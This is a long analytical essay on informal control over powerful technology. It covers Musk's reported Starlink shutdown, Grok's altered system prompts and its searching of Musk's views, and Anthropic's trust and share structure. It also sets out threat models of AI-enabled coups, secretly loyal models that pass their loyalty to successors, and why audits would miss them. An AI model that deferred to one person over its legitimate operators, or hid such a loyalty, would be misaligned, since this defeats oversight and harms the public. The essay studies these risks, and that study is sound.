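In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a Starlink shutdown in late September 2022, while Ukrainian troops were retaking land around the southern city of Kherson. Three people familiar with the order said Musk gave it to Michael Nicolls, a senior engineer in California (reprinted in Daily Asian Age as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory*, 2025). One of them said Nicolls told colleagues, "We have to do this." Staff then deactivated at least a hundred terminals.

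Surveillance drones lost their connection and artillery units struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said troops therefore failed to surround a Russian position at the town of Beryslav. The shutdown delayed the advance but did not stop it, and Ukraine later retook both Beryslav and Kherson.

A SpaceX spokesperson called the report "inaccurate" but did not identify any errors, and neither Musk nor Nicolls responded. In March 2025 Musk had promised that Starlink would "never turn off its terminals", as Zadorozhnyy noted in *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. He had also said that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off", according to KRDO.

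The evidence for the outage is strong because several people who experienced it described it to Reuters. The evidence that Musk ordered it is weaker because it comes from three anonymous sources, though SpaceX's denial included no details that would count against their account. Musk's reason is even less certain. The three sources believed he feared that Russia would respond to a Ukrainian advance with nuclear weapons. Reuters could not establish exactly when he gave the order or how long the outage lasted.

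People often confuse this episode with a dispute about Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had ordered Starlink to turn off its coverage of Crimea in September 2022, because he thought a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships there could start a nuclear war. Musk replied that Starlink had never covered Crimea and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to turn it on. Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed. Around Kherson, by contrast, Musk reportedly cut off service that soldiers were already using in battle.

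Musk had some grounds for what he reportedly did. According to Fortune (2023), he had no military contract when he refused the Crimea request and had been providing terminals to Ukraine for free. A company that donates a communications service can reasonably object to its use in attacks, and some senior American officials shared his fear of escalation. But a shutdown without warning in the middle of an operation is much harder to defend. When Ukrainian officials telephoned the Pentagon during the outage, the people there could tell them little about the cause. Musk did not have to justify his choice to Congress and to allies, as a president would have, or even admit that he had made it.

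The United States then began to pay for the service. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed a contract to buy Starlink services for Ukraine (Inquirer Technology's *SpaceX's Starlink wins Pentagon contract for satellite services to Ukraine*, 2023). The contract cost $23 million and ran for about a year, The Japan Times (2024) reported. In December 2024 another contract gave 2,500 more Ukrainian terminals access to Starshield, an encrypted military version of Starlink, bringing the total to 3,000 (Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine's Access to Starshield*, 2024). By August 2026 SpaceX put the value of its Starshield contracts with the US government at more than $6 billion (EconoTimes' *SpaceX Wins More Than $6 Billion in Starshield Government Contracts*).

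A contract lets the government enforce SpaceX's promises in court, but SpaceX still operates the satellites. During a quarrel with Trump in 2025, Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. He withdrew the threat, but NASA's lawyers had felt they had to consider whether it counted as notice that SpaceX was ending the contract, according to the Reuters investigation. The government's dependence also affects the price. In May 2026, during the war with Iran, SpaceX argued that the Pentagon should pay more for Starlink (Jeans, 2026, *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war*).

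The contracts did not settle who controls the service either. On the night of 13 October 2026, Ukrainian military terminals began losing their connection when they moved fast, which disrupted drone flights. Ukraine said that SpaceX had restricted the service, according to Defense News' *What is Starshield, SpaceX's military version of Starlink?* (2026). Two American officials and one Western official said the order came from inside the White House (The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, 2026). A senior American official denied that Trump had asked for it, and the White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). On 20 October, CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* attributed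 the decision to Musk.

All the accounts that name a decision-maker rely on anonymous sources. They can be reconciled if the White House asked for the limits and Musk chose to comply, but nobody has shown that this happened. By 15 October the terminals worked again at speeds of up to 160 kilometres an hour. Senator Tillis, a Republican, announced an inquiry into the Pentagon's role.

Ukrainian officials had faced the same uncertainty that summer. Musk allowed them to use Starlink in occupied parts of Ukraine but not inside Russia, so President Zelensky asked Trump for help, according to Fortune (2026). The *Financial Times* reported that Musk was open to allowing its use inside Russia but thought the White House had to decide. Three sources told The Kyiv Independent that he still opposed it. In November a Ukrainian diplomat said the contract for Starshield would expire in 2027 and Ukraine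 urgently wanted talks on a new one (The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says*, 2026). That contract is with the American government, so Ukraine has no agreement of its own that it could enforce against SpaceX.

### How a system prompt steers a chatbot

A chatbot produces each answer from the text it is given. That text begins with the system prompt, which an operator might use to give the chatbot a name, set its tone or tell it not to offer medical advice. Users do not normally see the system prompt. Because the developer has trained the model to give these instructions high priority, a single added sentence can affect millions of conversations. Such a change is quick to make and undo because it leaves the model weights unchanged.

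This kind of control is quick but imprecise. The model may fail to follow an instruction, or may apply it where the writer did not intend. An instruction written for one political question can affect answers about sport, and users are then likely to notice.

### Three changes to Grok

Grok answers questions in its own app and replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. In February 2025, users asked it who spread the most misinformation on X. Grok displayed some of its reasoning, which mentioned an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the instruction existed. He said an employee who had come from OpenAI had added it without asking anyone, and that Musk had not been involved. xAI removed the instruction, and Babuschkin said the company deliberately let users see its prompts.

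The second incident was more conspicuous. On 14 May Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts on unrelated subjects, including baseball. xAI said the next day that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process. xAI did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

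Both changes matched views Musk had expressed in public. He had often complained about how the media treated him, and had made similar claims about his native South Africa. This does not show that he asked for either change. An employee could have acted without instruction to please him, or because they shared his opinions. But the only account of who was responsible came from a company Musk controlled, and no outside investigator has published a check of it.

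The third incident followed an update to Grok that Musk described in early July as a significant improvement. On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Because xAI now published Grok's prompts, readers could see that the company had recently told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them. xAI deleted that line and many of the posts, and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text on X.

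On 12 July xAI apologised and gave a fuller explanation. It blamed an update to the software that fed instructions to Grok on X. The update had brought old code back into use for 16 hours, including instructions to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people. As a result, xAI said, Grok had copied extremist users. The company said it had removed the code and redesigned the system, and it promised to publish the new prompt. This time it blamed no individual. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please its users.

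A different problem appeared the same week in Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July. Users found that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. Willison, the programmer who later wrote about the Colossus deal, asked it to choose a side between Israel and the Palestinians in one word. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before it replied. Willison found no instruction in the prompt that told it to do this, and he thought the behaviour was probably unintended.

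xAI's explanation was similar. When a user asked Grok 4 for its opinion, the model reasoned that it had none of its own, but that xAI had built it, and so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said. The company added an instruction that Grok should base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. That was a sensible repair, but a chatbot had deferred to its owner although, by xAI's account, nobody had told it to.

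Grok's problems continued in November 2025, when its answers to users described Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk said people had manipulated it with their questions. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Governments can act against a chatbot when its output is public and plainly harmful, but they would find it harder to act against a slight political slant.

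SpaceX's takeover of xAI in February 2026 put Starlink and Grok in the same company, and only Elon Musk can remove himself as its chief executive. The reviews that xAI promised in May 2025 may stop an employee from editing Grok's prompt at night. They offer less protection against a change that Musk wants, because the reviewers work for him.

### What made the changes visible

In each case somebody noticed that something had happened, but that did not always reveal who was responsible.

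| Case | How people noticed | How the person responsible became known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root servers, 1998 | By Gilmore's account, an operator reported Postel's request | Postel had signed the email |
| Starlink, 2022 | Soldiers lost their connections | Three unnamed people told Reuters, nearly three years later, that it was Musk; SpaceX disputes the report |
| Grok, February 2025 | Users saw the instruction in Grok's displayed reasoning | xAI blamed an employee but did not name them |
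| Grok, May 2025 | Grok raised South Africa in unrelated conversations | xAI named nobody |
| Grok, July 2025 | Grok praised Hitler in public | xAI blamed old code and named nobody |

Postel could not act alone or in secret because he needed independent organisations to change their own machines. Each could refuse or tell somebody else, and one apparently did. Musk needed only his own staff. The soldiers knew their terminals had failed but could not tell whether this was due to a fault, sabotage or a decision by SpaceX. Russia had attacked another satellite operator's network earlier in the war, so sabotage was a reasonable guess.

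People noticed the changes to Grok largely because they were clumsy. Millions of people could see its replies on X, and the instructions were in ordinary English. A more careful change, affecting only private conversations on a few subjects, might have gone unnoticed. The known cases are therefore weak evidence of how often people make such changes.

Published prompts make changes to a model's instructions easier to catch. In September 2025 the *New York Times* reported that it had put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of its instructions. By July the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those on government and the economy, and to the left on some social issues. Journalists could do this because they could compare versions of the text. But a published prompt is useful only if it contains everything the operator tells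 the model, and in July some of Grok's instructions came from old code.

A change made in training is harder to see. Training adjusts billions or trillions of weights, and no single weight represents an opinion about Musk. Companies rarely publish the weights of their best models, so most outsiders cannot compare them before and after a change. Those who could would find differences everywhere, because ordinary training changes the weights too. Asking the model is also unreliable, because it may not be able to describe how training changed it.

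People can still study how the model behaves, but they have to ask the right questions often enough. If training had given a model a slant that showed in one of every thousand relevant conversations (an invented figure), a tester who tried 200 would have an 18 per cent chance of seeing it even once (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 3,000 conversations. Even then, a single odd answer would look like an ordinary chatbot mistake. If the slant appeared only in circumstances the tester never thought to try, more conversations of the same kind would not help.

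Intent is also harder to prove when a bias comes from training rather than from a prompt. An instruction to ignore criticism of Musk could hardly have got into a prompt by accident, but a model can pick up a bias from its training data without anyone intending it. Grok 4's prompt contained no instruction to search for Musk's posts, and users noticed the searches only because xAI displayed them. If the model had given the same answers without searching, users would have had much less evidence. The same difficulty would face anyone looking for a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden tendency to serve one person over a system's legitimate operators.

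Training a large model takes weeks or months of expensive computing time and the work of many people, who leave records of the data and code they used. A lone employee would therefore find it harder to change a model through training than to edit its prompt, and colleagues would have more time to notice. But an owner can order the work. In June 2025 Musk announced that xAI would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", correct what he regarded as errors, and train a model on the result. People outside the company cannot check how much of this xAI did.

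## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: an unelected body meant as a check

The five-seat Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of Anthropic's directors, though its trustees have no money in the company. No voters, legislature or shareholders' meeting chose the trustees, so by the usual measures they are hardly more accountable than Musk, who can order xAI to retrain Grok and whom no other shareholder can outvote. Unlike Musk, they are supposed to be a check on the people who run the company.

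Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI since its restructuring. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors with the right incentives at "key junctures", when its decisions could have consequences far outside the company.

Suppose, with invented figures, that delaying a model would cost shareholders $10 billion and remove a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would do $2 trillion of damage. The delay would save $20 billion on average, twice its cost. But if shareholders would bear only $100 billion of the damage, the delay would save them $1 billion on average, and a board that answered only to them would release the model without the delay.

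### How the trustees choose directors

In 2023, Anthropic created a special class of shares, called Class T, for the Trust. The Trust cannot earn anything from these shares, but they let it elect and remove directors. The number of directors the Trust could elect rose to a majority of the board as time passed and Anthropic raised more money.

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The first five were Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil "Buddy" Shah, Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson. By October 2026 only Shah was left. He chairs the Trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other trustees at that time as Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve;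 and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined in January (Anthropic, 2026) but was no longer on the list.

The Trust has elected four directors.

| Director | Background | On the board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jay Kreps | Software executive | 2024 to May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | Since 2025 |
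| Chris Liddell | Former White House official | Since early 2026 |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | Since April 2026 |

The board has seven seats. Before Anthropic listed its shares, the three that the Trust did not fill belonged to Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Narasimhan's appointment gave the Trust's choices a majority for the first time, but that majority lasted only about a month because Kreps resigned in May. The Trust had still not replaced him on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Under the company's charter at that time, the chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. For at least four months, then, the Trust's three directors could not outvote the other three,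 although the Trust had the right to fill the empty seat.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy. They can advise, and they choose the people who oversee management. The charter also entitled them to advance notice of some decisions, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else or transferring a majority of the shares. The notice would give them time to press their directors to stop the deal.

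### The founders' share

Until 2026, Anthropic's founders had no extra voting power. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company planned to give them some to protect them from outside shareholders. The prospectus of 26 October set out five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
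| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and the founders | Up to 49.9 per cent on general matters | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent on general matters | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

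The founders' 50.1 per cent comes from a single Class F share, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. They also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, together roughly a tenth of the company. They have promised to give away 80 per cent of their stock, but this would not reduce their Class F votes. According to Rijo, Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, under agreements the charities cannot revoke.

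The founders use their votes to elect the directors whom the Trust does not choose. If most founders cannot agree, the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a split among the founders would give public investors more influence. The share disappears once the company that holds it has included fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Staggered terms make it harder for a new majority of shareholders to replace the board quickly.

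Anthropic justified the founders' power by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", in a draft of the filing that Reuters saw and Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) republished. The founders may well understand the mission better than a pension fund does, but unlike the trustees, they hold fortunes in Anthropic stock, and some of them run the company that the board is supposed to oversee. The founders' share and the Trust both protect Anthropic from investors, but only the Trust gives power to people who have nothing to gain from Anthropic's profits.

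### What suppliers can still influence

Amazon and Google were due to own more than a quarter of Anthropic together. Their stakes would be in Class N shares, which generally convert to voting Class A shares only if sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

Their remaining influence comes from what Anthropic still needs. At the listing, Google bought about $10 billion of shares. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the purchase cut the further money Anthropic could request from Google, subject to conditions, from $20 billion to $10 billion. Google therefore had less to withhold. Outsiders cannot tell how demanding Google's conditions are because Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets in the published contracts. It also withheld the amounts of computing capacity that determine when it can get some of Amazon's money.

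Broadcom, which supplies AI chips, leases equipment to Anthropic, has agreed to take up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November. The notes normally carry 9 per cent interest, but those issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period" carry 13 per cent. If Anthropic issued all $42 billion at the higher rate, the interest would cost almost $1.7 billion more a year. This gives Anthropic a financial reason to take the contract seriously, whether or not Broadcom has a board seat.

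The listing gave Anthropic much more room to refuse. It sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each and expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private sale (Anthropic, 2026). But that would cover little more than a quarter of the $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases disclosed in the prospectus (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*). If a Trust-elected board delayed a model, Anthropic would still have to pay for the data centres built to run it.

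### Criticisms and Anthropic's replies

For three years, outsiders could not check how the Trust worked because Anthropic did not publish the agreement that governs it. Four days before the prospectus appeared, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, called the Trust opaque and noted that it could block important decisions under undisclosed terms. Anthropic then filed the trust agreement and an agreement among the founders with the prospectus. The filing largely answers the complaint about secrecy, though Anthropic made it only when it wanted to sell shares to the public.

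Anthropic said from the start that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and called this a failsafe for an experimental arrangement. The charter contained no such mechanism in October, so loops concluded that it must be in the trust agreement. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz wrote that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. This makes it harder for outside investors to dismantle the Trust, which suits its purpose, but leaves that power with the people the trustees are most likely to disagree with.

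It is sensible to have some way to change a novel arrangement, since trustees who made terrible choices would otherwise be almost impossible to stop. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if the Class T share passed to someone with no duty to the mission, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the rules on public benefit.

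The Trust has also used its powers slowly. There could be an innocent reason for the empty board seat, because few people have the right experience and no conflict of interest with a company that sells to almost every industry. But filling the seat is urgent if the Trust is meant to be ready for a crisis, because the vacancy removes the Trust's majority. There is no public sign that the Trust has ever removed a director or made management reverse a decision. In the first weeks of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the company's statements did not mention the Trust. It may have advised privately, and a good overseer may rarely need to intervene in public, but outsiders could not distinguish that from an overseer who never intervenes.

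Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and the appointments support him. The prospectus lists AI safety first among the areas of expertise intended for trustees, but none of the four trustees in October had made a career in it, though Christiano, one of the first five, had. Bernanke's experience of financial crises and Fontaine's of national security are useful to a company that worries about both, but neither man could easily judge the quality of a safety test. They would have to rely on experts, perhaps including staff of the company they are meant to check.

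Nobody outside the Trust appoints the trustees or ordinarily removes them. Ordinary citizens cannot sue Anthropic for neglecting its public purpose, but shareholders can, and the listing made this much easier. Shareholders in a private public benefit corporation need 2 per cent of the shares to sue, which would have cost about $19 billion at investors' valuation of Anthropic in May. Now that the company is listed, they need only $2 million worth, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. But most people who hold that much stock would rather Anthropic made more money, and if they did sue, the directors could probably defend themselves by giving any plausible reason for how they balanced profit against the public purpose.

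The Trust weakens one ordinary check. Because it controls a majority of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules, so its nominating committee does not have to be fully independent. Anthropic has put Daniela Amodei on that committee. However, two of the Trust's choices, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee.

Anthropic's main answer on accountability is to publish more. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which it plans to issue every year, ends with a commentary from the Trust. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". Dario Amodei has also promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. The evaluators could discover things management would never tell the trustees, but they would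 have no power to stop a release. When Reuters asked about the governance plan in October, Anthropic declined to comment.

### Could the Trust dismiss a chief executive and make it last?

The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly. They would need the votes of four of the seven directors, and could replace any of their own directors who refused. If the fourth Trust seat were still empty, they would have to fill it first, since three votes out of six are not a majority. Neither the founders nor Google or Amazon could use their general votes to remove the Trust's directors.

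Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did when its board dismissed Altman. Google could offer them jobs, as Microsoft did for OpenAI's employees, because it has its own frontier laboratory and plenty of computing power. Six other co-founders might leave with Amodei.

In some ways the Trust would start from a better position than OpenAI's board. Anthropic has a lot of cash, and its shares trade publicly, so employees would not depend on one private sale. Its directors include people who have run big companies, and they could also learn from OpenAI's mistakes by collecting evidence, preparing a successor and explaining the decision to staff on the first day. But if Mowshowitz is right about the override, the founders and employees would have a legal way to defeat the Trust, whereas OpenAI's staff could only threaten to resign.

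The trustees could probably make a dismissal last if several founders agreed with them, because the founders and staff would then be unlikely to unite against the trustees. They would probably lose if the founders were united and had the employees' loyalty. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the power to stop something is "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it, and the Trust's power to change Anthropic's leadership has never been tested in public. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told the Associated Press that the real test of Anthropic's commitment will come when the public benefit "becomes costly", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

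### When insulation protects the public

Many countries insulate their central banks from politics for a similar reason. A government facing an election may want lower interest rates to boost the economy, even if they cause inflation later. Legislatures therefore let officials with long terms set the rates. Governors of the Federal Reserve can serve for 14 years, so they can raise rates without fearing the next election, much as Anthropic's trustees can support a delay without losing money.

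But the president nominates the Federal Reserve's governors and the Senate votes on them. The chair regularly answers questions in Congress, which can rewrite the bank's mandate. The bank also aims for 2 per cent inflation, so anyone can see when it misses. Bernanke had to defend his decisions in that way when he ran the bank. As a trustee, he needs only the other trustees' approval to stay. The trustees are supposed to protect the long-term benefit of humanity, which has no regularly published measure comparable to the inflation rate.

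The comparison is a little unfair to the Trust, which has much less power than a central bank. Trustees who can only choose overseers need less supervision than officials who set a country's interest rates. Insulation is also easier to defend when it removes pressure that would have harmed the public, such as pressure from investors for an early release. But investors also dismiss executives who run a company badly or mislead its board, and if investors cannot do this, somebody else has to.

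Anthropic relies on the Trust to act as a check. The founders' 50.1 per cent would protect the public if the founders always put the mission first, but otherwise it would mainly protect their own position. The Trust therefore has to be able to act against them. An elected legislature can change the rules when a central bank's officials fail, but if the trustees are too timid, the people with the clearest power to change the rules are the founders and employees whom the trustees failed to restrain.

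## What the cases have in common and what AI changes

Anthropic's trustees have never clashed in public with the founders whose power they are meant to check. Most of the other people in these cases met resistance, or at least their jobs ended. The table briefly answers the five questions for each case. Several entries rest on disputed or anonymous accounts, especially those on Starlink, Grok and the National Security Agency (NSA).

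| Case | Lever | Who could remove them | Who knew | Whose cooperation they needed | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| J. Edgar Hoover | Files and investigations | The president or attorney general | Presidents and Congress knew parts; the rest came out in 1975 | FBI staff | He died in office |
| Vladimiro Montesinos | Cash, tapes and military promotions | Fujimori, at great risk to himself | Many suspected, but few had proof | More than 1,600 people | A leaked tape brought him down |
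| David Sacks | Advice to the president | The president | The public knew his post, but not what his investments were worth | Trump and department heads | He moved to an advisory council |
| Elon Musk at DOGE | The president's trust | The president | Everyone, though his legal role was in dispute | Agency heads who signed orders | He left as his 130 days ran out |
| Laura Loomer | A meeting with the president | Nobody, but Trump could stop seeing her | The press, within days | Trump | No known end |
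| Susie Wiles | Access to the president | The president | Officials and companies | Department heads | Trump replaced her |
| The NSA's request on cryptography | The government's power over the companies | The president can replace its head | Few people until December 2026 | Three AI companies | Unresolved |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's staff | A job offer and a threat to resign | Nobody could stop them together | Everyone | Nearly all 770 employees | Altman returned within five days |
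| Sheikh Tahnoon | Investment money and state office | His brother | His AI deals were public; his stake in World Liberty was secret for a year | American officials who control chip exports | Continuing |
| Jon Postel | Engineers' trust | The government that paid for his work | Server operators at once, officials within days | Several independent operators | He reversed the change after six days |
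| Musk and Starlink, 2022 | Satellite coverage | No outsider | Soldiers noticed at once; his reported order came out in 2025 | A few SpaceX staff | The Pentagon began paying for the service |
| xAI employees blamed for changing Grok | The system prompt | xAI | Users, quickly | Nobody, by xAI's account | xAI removed the changes |
| Anthropic's trustees | Votes for most directors | The other trustees; perhaps founders and employees together | The full terms became public in October 2026 | Four of seven directors | Continuing |

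### Speed, secrecy and endings

Technical control worked fastest. Somebody changed Grok's instructions in the middle of the night, and Postel needed only to send an email. The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 worked nearly as fast, because Anthropic could switch off its own models. Money worked more slowly. Microsoft had funded OpenAI for four years before its influence became obvious, when OpenAI's staff wanted somewhere else to work.

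The quick changes were also the easiest to reverse, although reversing a change does not undo its effects. Ukrainian artillery units could reconnect to Starlink, but they could not get back the chance they lost at Beryslav. Hoover and Montesinos built their files and networks over years, and Hoover held power for 48 years and Montesinos for about ten.

Most of these people had well-known positions, but particular acts or deals stayed hidden, such as Tahnoon's purchase of half of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company or the order that Musk reportedly gave his engineers. A public register of advisers and investors would have listed most of the names in the table but missed many of these important acts and deals.

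Advisers lost their posts most easily, usually because the president wanted someone else or because they had served the number of days allowed. No court or shareholder vote removed anyone in the table. Publicity ended Montesinos's power because his position depended on a president who was already unpopular. Publicity affected Musk much less because the people who read about Starlink had no vote at SpaceX.

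### Did it matter how many people had to help?

A reassuring explanation for these endings, which fits some of the cases, is that people with informal power need many helpers, any of whom can refuse or talk. One of the operators Postel emailed apparently reported him, the FBI's new director told his staff not to answer Musk's email for the time being, and Montesinos's bookkeeper took the tape that ruined him.

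Hoover needed the help of thousands of people, and they gave it for decades. Montesinos's network is even harder to explain. If each of its 1,600 members had independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing him in any given year, the chance that at least one would do so was 80 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁶⁰⁰). But they did not decide independently, because the tapes incriminated them too. McMillan and Zoido report that more than 1,400 Peruvians later faced criminal charges for their part in the network. The accusations that did appear had little effect while he controlled the main television channels.

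Other cases needed hardly anyone. Loomer had to persuade one man, and Musk reportedly needed only a few of his own staff to cut off Starlink.

Staff can restrain a leader only if they disagree with him. At OpenAI, most of them backed the chief executive, which protected him from the board meant to oversee him.

The helpers' independence therefore matters more than their number. Postel's operators lost nothing by reporting him, whereas Montesinos's judges and generals had taken his money. The need for cooperation limits informal power only when some of the people needed can refuse without serious harm to themselves and someone able to act will listen to them.

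### The argument about AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove this limit. They mean systems that are better than the top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. In April 2025, they thought such systems could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. They argue that a small group or even one person could use them to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. They give three reasons.

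The first is that AI workers could be loyal to one leader. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who sometimes refuse orders. AI systems that replaced these people might not refuse. Nobody would need to plan this as a step towards a coup. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he can reasonably ask for military machines that obey him. Their designers might train them to follow both the law and his orders without settling which comes first. In a war or an emergency, officials might accept these machines because they feared falling behind an enemy.

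The second is secret loyalty. A chief executive might replace his engineers with obedient AI systems and order them to build a next generation that secretly serves him. Each generation could pass the loyalty on to its successor, and an army might eventually buy systems descended from them. The army might test those systems thoroughly, but the loyalty would have entered the company's models years earlier. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports an experiment on small models in which outside tests mostly missed a hidden loyalty but checks of the training data caught it.

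The third is exclusive access. Training costs are rising, so fewer companies may be able to compete at the frontier. Once AI does most AI research, the leading company could pull far ahead, and fewer people besides its executives would need to know what its newest model could do. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them. Forethought points out that a few months of exclusive use could become an enormous advantage if progress sped up.

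These dangers could reinforce one another. A person with exclusive access to the best model could use it to hide a loyalty so that weaker models could not detect it. A general or president could ask it how to get obedient systems past a sceptical legislature.

But the argument depends on several things going wrong together. Armies or governments would have to hand important work to AI without keeping people who could stop it, and the checks on loyalty would have to fail. If several companies had models of similar quality, auditors could use one company's model to examine another's. A leader who replaced his officials with AI would also depend on data centres, chips, electricity and people to do repairs, and the owner of a data centre might be harder to dismiss than an official.

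### Montesinos with an AI workforce

Peru gives a rough test of how much AI could change, because the records show whom Montesinos paid and what he wanted from them.

| Whom he paid | What he needed | Could AI replace them? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence staff | Phone taps, accounts and reports | Mostly |
| Tabloid newspapers | Headlines and attacks on critics | AI could write them, but would still need readers |
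| Military commanders | The obedience of armed soldiers | Only if machines replaced the soldiers |
| Members of Congress | Votes | No, while the law gives votes to people |
| Judges | Rulings | AI could draft them, but a judge had to sign |
| Television owners | Silence, and control of the news | No, while people watched their channels |

Montesinos paid many of these people much more for their legal powers than for their work. McMillan and Zoido describe how he offered a Supreme Court judge, Alipio Montes de Oca, the presidency of the national elections board and an extra $10,000 a month. He bribed a congressman to steer a committee's investigation away from his money; the congressman sat on that committee. Fujimori's last prime minister admitted taking $30,000 a month from him. An AI system, however capable, could not have voted in Congress or ruled on an election. Most of the bribe money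 went to television, so replacing everyone else with AI would have saved Montesinos little.

AI would have saved Montesinos a lot of time. He said on one tape that he met the television owners every day at half past twelve to plan the evening news. AI could have watched every channel for him, including the small cable station he ignored, but it could not have made that station's owners sell.

He would have gained most by replacing his bookkeeper with AI, which would have had no reason to resent him. But another employee might still have copied its records, or the system might have refused to hide bribes. Today he and the congressman he was filmed paying could also say that the video was made with AI, and enough people might believe them to prevent mass protests.

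The generals matter most to Forethought's argument. In 1992 Fujimori closed Congress and suspended the constitution, but foreign and domestic opinion still mattered to him, and he held elections again in 1995. AI could not have cast congressmen's votes for Montesinos, but an army of obedient machines might have let Fujimori rule without them. A ruler with such an army would have less reason to buy votes in Congress, because he could close it and keep it closed.

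### Who may use Mythos

Claude Mythos is the clearest existing example of selective access to a powerful model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations. According to the announcement, as quoted by Willison (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers, perhaps including some less committed to safety, to have similar models soon, and it wanted the people who maintain important software to fix it before then.

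This is a strong reason, because publishing the model at once would have given it to criminals and the people trying to stop them on the same day. Forethought itself recommends using powerful hacking abilities to secure critical systems before anyone deploys them widely, as long as several people monitor how they are used.

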